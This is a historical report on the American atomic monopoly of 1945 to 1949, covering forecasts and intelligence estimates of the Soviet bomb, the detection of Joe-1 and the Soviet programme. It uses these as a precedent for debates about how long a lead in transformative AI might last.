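# The United States atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent for a short-lived technological lead

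## The four years in outline, and the terms needed

The atomic monopoly was the period in which the United States alone had atomic bombs. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon*, dates it from 16 July 1945, when American scientists set off the first atomic explosion in the New Mexico desert, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. It lasted four years, one month and thirteen days. American intelligence named the Soviet test Joe-1 (the Soviets called the device RDS-1). The test came sooner than nearly every American official had expected. During the monopoly, the United States did not go to war with the Soviet Union or make it give up its bomb project, and it failed to win Soviet agreement to an international authority over atomic energy.

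### What an atomic bomb needs

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. In *Building the Bombs*, a history of the American weapons plants, Loeber (2002) equates the energy in one kilogram of uranium-235 with that of 17,000 tons of TNT. To use an atomic bomb in war, a country needs fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium), a design that makes the material supercritical fast enough, and an aircraft able to carry the bomb.

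Producing the material was the great industrial problem. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in several ways. One method used magnets to bend streams of charged uranium atoms, and the heavier atoms swung wider than the lighter ones. Another, gaseous diffusion, passed a uranium gas through a barrier with tiny holes, which the lighter atoms got through slightly faster. Each diffusion stage raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only 1.0014, and Loeber gives the number of stages as about 4,000. Over 4,000 stages, the ratio would rise by a factor of about 270, from 1 to 140 to nearly 2 to 1.

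The other route is to make a new element, plutonium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Plutonium differs chemically from uranium, so chemists can extract it, which is simpler and cheaper than sorting uranium atoms by weight. The project built its plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Reactors also produce some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off stray neutrons, and this made the bomb harder to design.

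The simplest bomb design was the gun, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. With plutonium, stray neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, therefore developed implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides until it is dense enough to explode. For a country building a uranium bomb, the hardest step is separating the isotopes. Plutonium, which the first Soviet device used, is easier to make but harder to turn into a bomb.

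The weapon was also difficult to carry. The uranium bomb of 1945 weighed 8,900 pounds and the plutonium bomb 10,300. Heavy B-29 bombers flew them to Japan from Tinian, a Pacific island 1,500 miles away that had the long runways such loads required.

### Chronology

- 16 July 1945: Manhattan Project scientists explode a plutonium implosion device in the Trinity test. The Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* gives the yield as 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. They do not test the gun design, in which they have more confidence and for which they have only enough uranium for one bomb.
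- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop the uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Loeber puts the deaths by the end of the year at 140,000 and 70,000. Japan offers to surrender within days and signs on 2 September.
- 15 November 1945: President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declare that no single nation can in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons.
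- December 1945: The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, agree to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
- 17 March 1946: An American committee completes the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for an international authority over dangerous atomic work.
- 14 June 1946: The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presents a version with penalties that no veto could block. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposes a ban on the weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards.
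- 31 December 1946: The Soviet Union abstains in the vote on Baruch's proposal. By early 1947 the plan is a dead letter, in the judgement of the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.
- 24 June 1948: The Soviet Union blocks the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supply the city by air until Moscow lifts the blockade on 12 May 1949.
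- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.
- 3 September 1949: An American weather aircraft picks up radioactive debris from the test on a flight from Japan to Alaska, as Burr (2009) recounts from declassified files.
- 23 September 1949: Truman announces that an atomic explosion has taken place in the Soviet Union. In the statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, he recalls the declaration of November 1945 and adds that his government had always taken this development into account.

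### What Britain and Canada contributed

The American bomb project grew partly out of research in Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, predicted in a memorandum that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would support an explosive chain reaction. Fakley, in *The British Mission*, describes the memorandum as the turning point for British research, which until then had been slow and discouraging. A government committee code-named MAUD took up the idea and by July 1941 had reported that a bomb was feasible. The report reached Washington with an estimate that ten kilograms would be enough for an explosion. Earlier estimates had been so high that producing enough material had looked impossible, and Loeber credits the British figure with helping to turn the American effort into a major project.

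Britain could not afford the factories, so under the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943 it joined the American programme as a junior partner. The two governments also promised not to use the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. The British team at Los Alamos grew to 19. One member, James Tuck, suggested the explosive lenses that make an implosion symmetrical, and another, William Penney, calculated the height for the drops over Japan (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, praised the British work but thought the United States could have managed without it. He may well have been right about 1944, when American spending far exceeded Britain's, but his view is harder to accept for 1941, when the MAUD report changed what American officials thought possible.

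The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* lists Canada's contributions as supplying and processing uranium, researching how to make and extract plutonium, and providing scientists and facilities. Canada's experimental reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, started up on 5 September 1945, the first outside the United States.

Neither partner got a bomb from the collaboration. After the war, American law ended cooperation on weapon design, and the British scientists lost access even to their own reports. Britain continued alone and tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Spies had helped the Soviet Union, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British Mission.

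### Three questions, and the terms for them

Arguments about the monopoly often fail to separate how long the American lead lasted, what the United States could have achieved with it, and what Washington tried to do with it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Whether four years is enough time to exploit a weapon depends on how many bombs the holder has and how much damage they can do. A government may also decline to use an overwhelming weapon, so the fact that the United States did not dominate the world in 1949 does not prove that it could not have.

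A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it, so its length depends on which capability is measured. The American lead was a little over four years from first test to first test. It was longer if measured by usable arsenals. Burr notes that at the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had very few bombs it could deliver, and that production in quantity began only in 1953.

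Superiority is having many more or better weapons than a rival who also has some. Joe-1, the first Soviet test, ended the American monopoly but not American superiority. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) overlook this distinction in *A Cold War Model for AI* when they write that the monopoly lasted four years before Soviet scientists "achieved parity", since one successful test left the Soviet Union far from parity.

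Two more terms describe ways of using a lead. A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. If an attack seems imminent, striking first is pre-emption, and the moral and legal arguments are different. Coercion is the use of threats to make another state do something or refrain from it. A monopolist can try coercion without dropping a bomb, so coercion is harder to detect in the historical record than war.

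The last two terms come from the debate about artificial intelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" for future systems that bring about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In this report it means AI powerful enough to change the economy or the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 as superiority great enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The definition concerns what the holder is able to do, so a state could have such an advantage for years without using it. Whether the United States had one between 1945 and 1949 therefore depends on bombs, aircraft and targets, not on Truman's intentions.

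### Why the episode comes up in arguments about AI

People who argue about AI races cite these years because one state then held a revolutionary weapon alone, knew that a rival wanted it, and had to decide what to do in the time it had. Some people now expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks) to gain global dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold this belief partly responsible for the danger of intense competition between the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that the United States must keep its lead, compares the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with that from nuclear weapons alone in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024).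 Opponents of racing draw on the same history. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) opens with the monopoly and the arms race that followed it, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the pursuit of monopoly as a first phase that gave way to mutual deterrence. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, focus more on the diplomacy and see the period as a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and concluded that such comparisons can supply concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ. That conclusion reasonably supports borrowing a concept, but not making a prediction, such as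 that an AI lead will also last about four years. For that, the two cases would have to be alike in the ways that determine how long the lead lasts.

### The evidence and its limits

The forecasts of a Soviet bomb survive in testimony, letters and intelligence estimates. Most forecasters hedged, and Gordin complains that few of them specified what "having a bomb" meant, so it is often unclear how wrong they were. Soviet and espionage records bear on how the bomb was built, but the Soviet archives remain partly closed, and Zaidi and Dafoe found relatively little historical work on the Soviet side of the control negotiations. The American files also have gaps. In 2008, 59 years after the first Soviet test, Joe-1, the CIA refused much of a request for papers on the intelligence work around it, and by 2009 the Truman Library had withdrawn previously open documents on its detection.

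Stockpile figures and war plans show how many weapons there were and how officers meant to use them, but not how a war would have gone. Memoranda from the policy debates record the arguments that officials wrote down, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Historians know what happened in the crises, especially Berlin, but have to guess what would have happened without the American monopoly. The negotiating record is full of public positions, which are a poor guide to what either government would have accepted in private.

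The atomic monopoly happened only once, and Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period as close to a single observation, since one large shock to the decisions of the time could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to put less weight on how things turned out and more on how decision makers formed their beliefs, took in information and chose. On that view, the four-year figure is of little use as an estimate for any other technology, and the reasons the monopoly lasted four years, rather than two or ten, are much more useful.

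## The forecasts: when American officials expected a Soviet bomb

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took a paper on the bomb to Truman on 25 April 1945, less than three months before the Trinity test. Stimson wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, though he did not say how many. He thought it practically certain that the United States would not hold that position alone for ever.

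Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime research, analysed the postwar control of atomic energy for Stimson in 1944. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, they expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. In June 1945, James Franck and other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report urging the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The report, as excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), forecast that after a first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The first Soviet test, Joe-1, came four years and six weeks after Trinity.

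Gordin writes that the Soviet test surprised everyone, including people who had predicted the date roughly correctly. Even so, expecting a short monopoly was respectable in 1945. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American control plan of March 1946, noted that arguments for a lasting American lead had met with widespread scepticism.

Most of the individual forecasts in the table come from Gordin, and most of the intelligence estimates come from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. Errors are measured from 29 August 1949, and "late" means the forecaster expected the bomb later than it came.

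| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 | Up to 1 year early |
| Groves, to the War Department | 28 September 1945 | 1950–55 | 1 to 6 years late |
| Groves, to the House | 9 October 1945 | 1950–65 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | 18 October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
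| Groves, to the Senate | 29 November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | 10 December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Vandenberg again | 18 April 1946 | By spring 1951 | None: the test fell within the limit |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA, estimate ORE 3/1 | 31 October 1946 | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years late |
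| CIA | 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953; no probable date given | At least 16 months late on the 1951 limit; over 3 years on the 1953 one |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | 14 April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date to check |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 to more than 20 years late |
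| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months late; nearly 4 years on the probable date |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | 23 July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months late |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months late; nearly 4 years on the probable date |

(The 1946 estimate came from the CIA's immediate predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group.)

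### Secret knowledge and vague definitions

Groves gave three estimates in nine weeks. In September 1945 he said the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at an ordinary peacetime pace. With a major effort, these figures put the bomb in 1950, a year after the actual first Soviet test, if the science and the industry could proceed together, and in 1953 if one had to follow the other. Gordin reads this overall as a ten-year estimate. By November Groves was telling the Senate 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, assuming the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In public he cited the war-damaged Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers.

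Groves knew more about the bomb project than anyone else, and his estimates were among the worst. Gordin finds that forecasters with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly, partly because forecasters disagreed about what made a bomb hard to build. Groves, who had built the Pentagon, thought the real secret of the bomb was the industry behind it. He also knew, as few others did, that the United States and Britain had secretly bought up nearly all the uranium then known. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. Institutional interests also affected the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb, while the Navy, perhaps fearing that the bomb would make it obsolete, favoured late ones.

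Bush and Conant are exceptions, since they stood near the top of the wartime programme and still estimated three or four years. Gordin's sample has only eight named people, and Groves and Compton gave the longest estimates. Access to secrets probably lengthened some estimates, but the evidence is too thin to support a general rule.

The forecasters were also predicting different things. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, producing fissile material, exploding a test device, holding a stockpile or being able to hit American cities. Gordin argues that the forecasters appeared to agree because they didn't specify which they meant. They could say "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 and mean a later date each time, and perhaps a different event.

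How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the definition chosen. ORE 3/1 predicted that the Soviet Union would bring a bomb to the stage of production between 1950 and 1953 and could have a stockpile by 1956. The Soviets began making deliverable weapons in quantity in 1953, so this first official estimate was about right on its own terms. The CIA's estimate of July 1948 cannot be defended in the same way, because it explicitly forecast the completion of the first bomb.

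### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The official estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical branch. Many of its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, and they hoped at first to follow Soviet work through published papers. Soviet security soon prevented this, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts had to infer progress from industrial capacity, supplies, and the size and location of plants. ORE 3/1 called such projections "at best educated guesswork".

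The analysts used the American programme as their template. In a report of 1 June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had made too little uranium metal for anything more than a very small pilot reactor, like the one that American scientists first ran in December 1942. Their worst case assumed that the Soviets would match the American pace from then on. The United States had taken thirty-one and a half months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding that interval to 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, and the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

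Steury argues that American experience did not provide a valid timeline, because the Soviets had published American information, espionage, German specialists and the certain knowledge that a bomb would work. But the dates suggest that the timeline was serviceable and that the analysts misjudged how far along it the Soviets were. The first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December 1946, as Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, later acknowledged in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Adding the American interval from first reactor to first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before Joe-1. So close a fit must be partly luck, since the Soviets' advantages happened to offset their shortages. The analysts came to believe that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, and Lowenhaupt calls this belief crucial to the earliest date in their later estimates, mid-1950.

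To get from mid-1950 to mid-1953, the analysts also had to assume that the Soviet Union was desperately short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits there, and the analysts assumed that this limited what the Soviets could build. Some ore from American and allied mines was at least half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often held only one or two per cent. The analysts also trusted Western export controls on uranium-processing equipment, which began in April 1946, and in March 1948 they judged that shortages of laboratory equipment were holding Soviet plants close to their limits. Steury thinks this faith in commercial isolation probably explains why the expected date moved to 1953.

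In July 1948, the CIA told Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that its earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It therefore raised the maximum number of bombs that the Soviets might have by 1955 to 20 if they completed the first in 1953 and 50 if they completed it in 1950, but it did not change those two dates. The analysts had learned that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was seriously worried about the lack of progress, which may have reassured them. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium, yet it settled on January 1951, so a belief in the shortage did not by itself require a date as late as 1953.

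### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the ceiling came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant reported in Berlin that it had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. The analysts knew that the German company Auergesellschaft had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, though the engineer believed it was a slowing agent in making atomic explosive. Auergesellschaft's research team, under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, was now working in the Soviet Union.

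By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month. (Steury says the plant shipped this amount, but Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, says it was the amount the Soviets wanted.) American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses, so the Soviet order was roughly 70 to 120 times as large. The comparison is a little misleading, because American plants normally used magnesium to make reactor uranium and had little other need for calcium. During the war, Bitterfeld had produced about five tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, as well as some 20 tons of alloys for railway bearings.

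The purity of the calcium was more revealing than the quantity. The Soviets wanted it so pure that the plant had to distil it, with less than one part per million of boron, an element that absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. German industry had never needed calcium that pure. By the end of 1947 Frank Spedding, an American specialist in uranium metal, had analysed samples and found the distilled product adequate by American atomic standards. An agent inside the works had also supplied papers showing that three railway wagons of calcium left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Riehl was making uranium.

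The analysts could work out from the calcium how much uranium the Soviets meant to process. Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In the June 1947 report, they inferred that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They then compared this with the ore estimate, which put Soviet stocks at 514 tons of uranium oxide and reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium. The reserves would have lasted about three years at 60 tons a month. Either one of the two figures was wrong or the Soviets were building plants they could not supply. The analysts concluded the latter, writing that the known reserves could not support a project of this size and that the programme was going badly.

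The calcium and ore figures conflicted until the Soviet test. In mid-1949, the stockpile of 680 tons of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tons and the maximum at 1,320. The analysts again used the ore figure to limit the number of reactors they assumed.

Analysts put the calcium evidence in their reports, compared it with the ore figures and judged that the ore figures outweighed it, so Burr is not quite right that ORE failed to consider it. Lowenhaupt blames hubris, writing that it did not occur to his colleagues that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the American figures for Soviet ore might be too low. Steury suggests that scientists who preferred hard data gave pre-war geology more weight than reports from agents. He also points out that none of ORE's roughly 80 estimates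 between 1946 and 1949 dealt with the Soviet bomb alone, but analysts were writing regular status reports on the Soviet project outside that series, so inattention cannot explain much of the error. A month after Joe-1, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and traced it to estimates of Soviet uranium that rested entirely on geological reasoning.

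British and American intelligence officers did not doubt what the calcium was for, and in the spring of 1948 they planned to contaminate it. They obtained a secret wartime stock of boron enriched in the isotope that absorbs neutrons. The British agent at Bitterfeld was to add it to the calcium so that uranium made with it would be useless. But distillation at the plant stopped for a year, and the agent, afraid that the Soviets would catch him, refused to add as much boron as the plan required. Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test, made the scheme pointless.

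Even if the analysts had believed the calcium figures, they probably would not have predicted 1949, because the tonnage indicated how large a programme the Soviets intended but little about when it would succeed. Believing the figures would, however, have removed their main reason for thinking that the programme was in trouble, and with it much of the case for 1953. The purity specifications were a better clue to the date. The November 1946 specifications rested on theoretical values, but in February 1947 the Soviets sent a more realistic set. The analysts attributed the change to measurements on a small model of part of a reactor. Lowenhaupt learned later that the first real reactor had started up between the two sets of specifications, on Christmas Day 1946.

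More information did not always improve the forecasts. When R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department introduced the joint estimate of 1 July 1949 to his superiors, he wrote that reliable intelligence, about a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, had for the first time replaced educated guesses. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and either heavy water or very pure graphite will do. Arneson explained that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. He did not rule out graphite, but reported that there were not even low-grade rumours of the Soviets making or buying any that was pure enough.

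The heavy-water programme was real, but the first bomb did not depend on it. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientist who led the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had inferred the choice of graphite from the calcium. The Soviets wanted calcium pure enough for a graphite reactor, although a heavy-water reactor would have tolerated far more impurities.

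### Were the better guesses right for the wrong reasons?

Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by about two years, and Groves in his worst estimate by sixteen. Gordin is reluctant to give the physicists much credit. In his account, they came closer because they thought mainly about the physics, the one part of the work that Stalin could not speed up by terror. Groves correctly expected scarce uranium, ruined heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians to hold the Soviets back, but he did not foresee that Stalin would force the whole economy towards the bomb at the civilians' expense.

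This is fair to Groves's reasoning about obstacles, but two parts of it are open to doubt. Besides physics, Bethe and Seitz assessed each country's incentives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium, which is close to the list Groves would have drawn up. And Groves had allowed for something like Stalin when he told the House in October 1945 that the difference between five years and twenty would depend entirely on how "all-out" the effort was. His shortest figure, five years, was only about a year too long. His mistake was to treat an all-out effort as the extreme case when it was the likely one, and the CIA's analysts did the same when they called the American wartime pace the worst case.

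Espionage also makes the forecasts harder to score. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, the first bomb would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, close to the dates forecast by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, and the British committee. None of these forecasters could have known how much the spies had passed on, and even in July 1950 the CIA held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. If Burr is right, the physicists judged quite well what the Soviets could do unaided, and their remaining error came from not knowing the extent of the spying. Senator Vandenberg is more likely to have come close without good reasons. He moved from two years to five within a few months, and his second figure was in line with what conservative journalists were writing.

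### How the United States detected Joe-1

The Soviet government could not be trusted to reveal when it had the bomb. In November 1947 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the atomic bomb had long ceased to be a secret, but the government kept silent after its first test. American officials learned of the test only because the Air Force was monitoring for foreign atomic explosions, a task that General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had assigned to the air forces in September 1947. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, just in time to pick up the test.

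The detection network's most useful instrument was a paper filter on a weather aircraft. An atomic explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which the wind carries for thousands of miles. When the aircraft that had left Japan on 3 September landed in Alaska, technicians passed its filters under a large Geiger counter and found radioactivity well above normal. The network's 111 earlier alerts had all turned out to have natural causes, such as earthquakes.

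Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, was therefore reasonably cautious when he gave Truman a report on the contamination on 9 September. According to Burr's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. The other possibilities he listed were gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford that had drifted west and then blown back, an accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and a volcano that had been active in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September. In *Report of Surveillance*, he wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a man-made explosion and asked Truman to treat the paper with extreme caution.

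Chemical analysis removed most of the doubt. Fission produces a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different known rates, so their proportions in a sample show how long ago they formed. An explosion creates them all at once, whereas a reactor produces them over months. The contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the samples separately, and the Los Alamos chemists found that most of the radioactivity came from fission products probably no more than a month old. After a warning from Washington, British aircraft caught more debris north of Scotland without waiting for their next routine flight on 14 September. The Navy found traces in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. Meteorologists then traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The Air Force's specialists concluded that it was a plutonium bomb with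 a uranium shell around the core, and a panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer agreed.

On 22 September 1949 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Secretary of Defense that he believed an atomic bomb had gone off. Truman announced the news the next day but spoke only of "an atomic explosion", a phrase that could also describe an accident. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts had still given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and thought that the Soviets were designing or building their production reactors (memorandum reprinted in CIA, 1994).

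On 17 October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimates had been wrong by only a few months. This was true of the earliest date they gave for a Soviet bomb, but the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the most probable date, which was later. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had found the best way to make a bomb without outside help, and Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science. A few months later, the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and passed information about it to the Soviets.

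## Soviet and espionage records: how the bomb was built in four years

Fuchs's confession in January 1950 gave Americans a simple explanation for the early Soviet test: spies had stolen the bomb. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* recalls that people in the West knew the first Soviet reactor and bomb were almost exact copies of American ones, while the equally simple official story in Russia credited only Soviet physicists and the government's powers of organisation. Historians could not test either version properly until the Soviet Union began to open up in the late 1980s. David Holloway of Stanford University then interviewed surviving scientists for his book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, draws on twelve books of documents published between 1998 and 2010. Both describe a project that ran well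 behind its 1945 plan, which called for a first test in 1947.

### Kurchatov's wartime laboratory

Between 1939 and 1941, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. They estimated the critical mass for a bomb at ten kilograms in a paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the two physicists started from a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was based on the same paper.

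Germany invaded in June 1941, and Soviet nuclear research largely stopped. That autumn the report of Britain's MAUD committee reached Moscow through a spy whom Holloway identifies as John Cairncross. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a bomb would take years to build. An intelligence officer later wrote in a letter that Beria also suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into vast spending on work with no future. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes the letter in its summary of Holloway's book.

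On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research. Igor Kurchatov took charge, and his Laboratory No. 2 opened in Moscow on 12 April 1943. By then he had read the MAUD report and concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He also received more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). When he learned that Enrico Fermi had run a reactor in Chicago, he chose plutonium as the main route to a bomb. Chernyshev calls this decision extremely risky, and nobody in the Soviet Union yet had any plutonium to study.

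The project remained small. Holloway thinks about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, worked on it in early 1945, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. The Soviet leaders had still not agreed to pay for factories, although their agents were reporting that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July and expected a yield of 5,000 tons of TNT.

### Stalin's crash programme

Hiroshima did persuade them, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria to direct all atomic work. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. A new First Chief Directorate was to build and run the plants. Kapitsa soon wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. By mid-1946 Kapitsa was out of the project, but Kurchatov stayed. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov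 to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, even though the country had just lost some 27 million people and most of its European part was in ruins.

The committee had no legal powers of its own, but its decisions usually became government decrees within a week. On 1 December 1945 the government ordered both a plutonium complex in the Urals (Combine No. 817, now called Mayak) and a gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium. The first Soviet reactor would not start for more than a year. Chernyshev notes that builders often began full-sized plants before the experimental ones had produced reliable data. Building in this order would have been reckless without the knowledge that such plants had already worked in the United States.

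The weapons laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11 (KB-11), got its orders on 21 June 1946 in a decree available in English as the Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946). In the decree, "jet engines" is code for the bombs and "heavy fuel" for plutonium. Khariton, the chief designer, had until 1 January 1948 to deliver for testing a plutonium bomb that was a counterpart of the Trinity device, and until 1 June 1948 to deliver a uranium counterpart of the gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He delivered the plutonium bomb twenty months late and missed the deadline for the uranium bomb.

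The same decree budgets 30 million rubles for the first buildings at KB-11, but ruble figures are a poor guide to the project's cost. The Interior Ministry, which ran the labour camps, was to do the construction. It could start without approved plans or estimates and charge whatever it spent.

Holloway cites official figures of over 600,000 people working on the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were mining or prospecting in the Soviet Union, so about half the workforce was finding or mining uranium. Over 200,000 more worked in construction. That leaves about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium complex together. The CIA had estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were involved, which was a reasonable estimate. Chernyshev gives only 63,208 for 1951, of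 whom 5,863 had a higher education, but he presumably leaves out the miners and builders.

Many of these people were prisoners. The police directorate that supervised uranium work grew out of the administration of mining camps, and the first head of its uranium institute had previously run the nickel works at Norilsk, where many convicts died. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Holloway's book, describes prisoners mining uranium in Central Asia, very few of whom were ever freed. According to Chernyshev, 45,000 builders with hardly any machinery finished the plutonium complex as fast as the Americans had finished theirs, but he does not say how many were convicts. None of the totals separates prisoners from paid workers, so the share of forced labour in the whole project remains uncertain.

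### From the first reactor to the test

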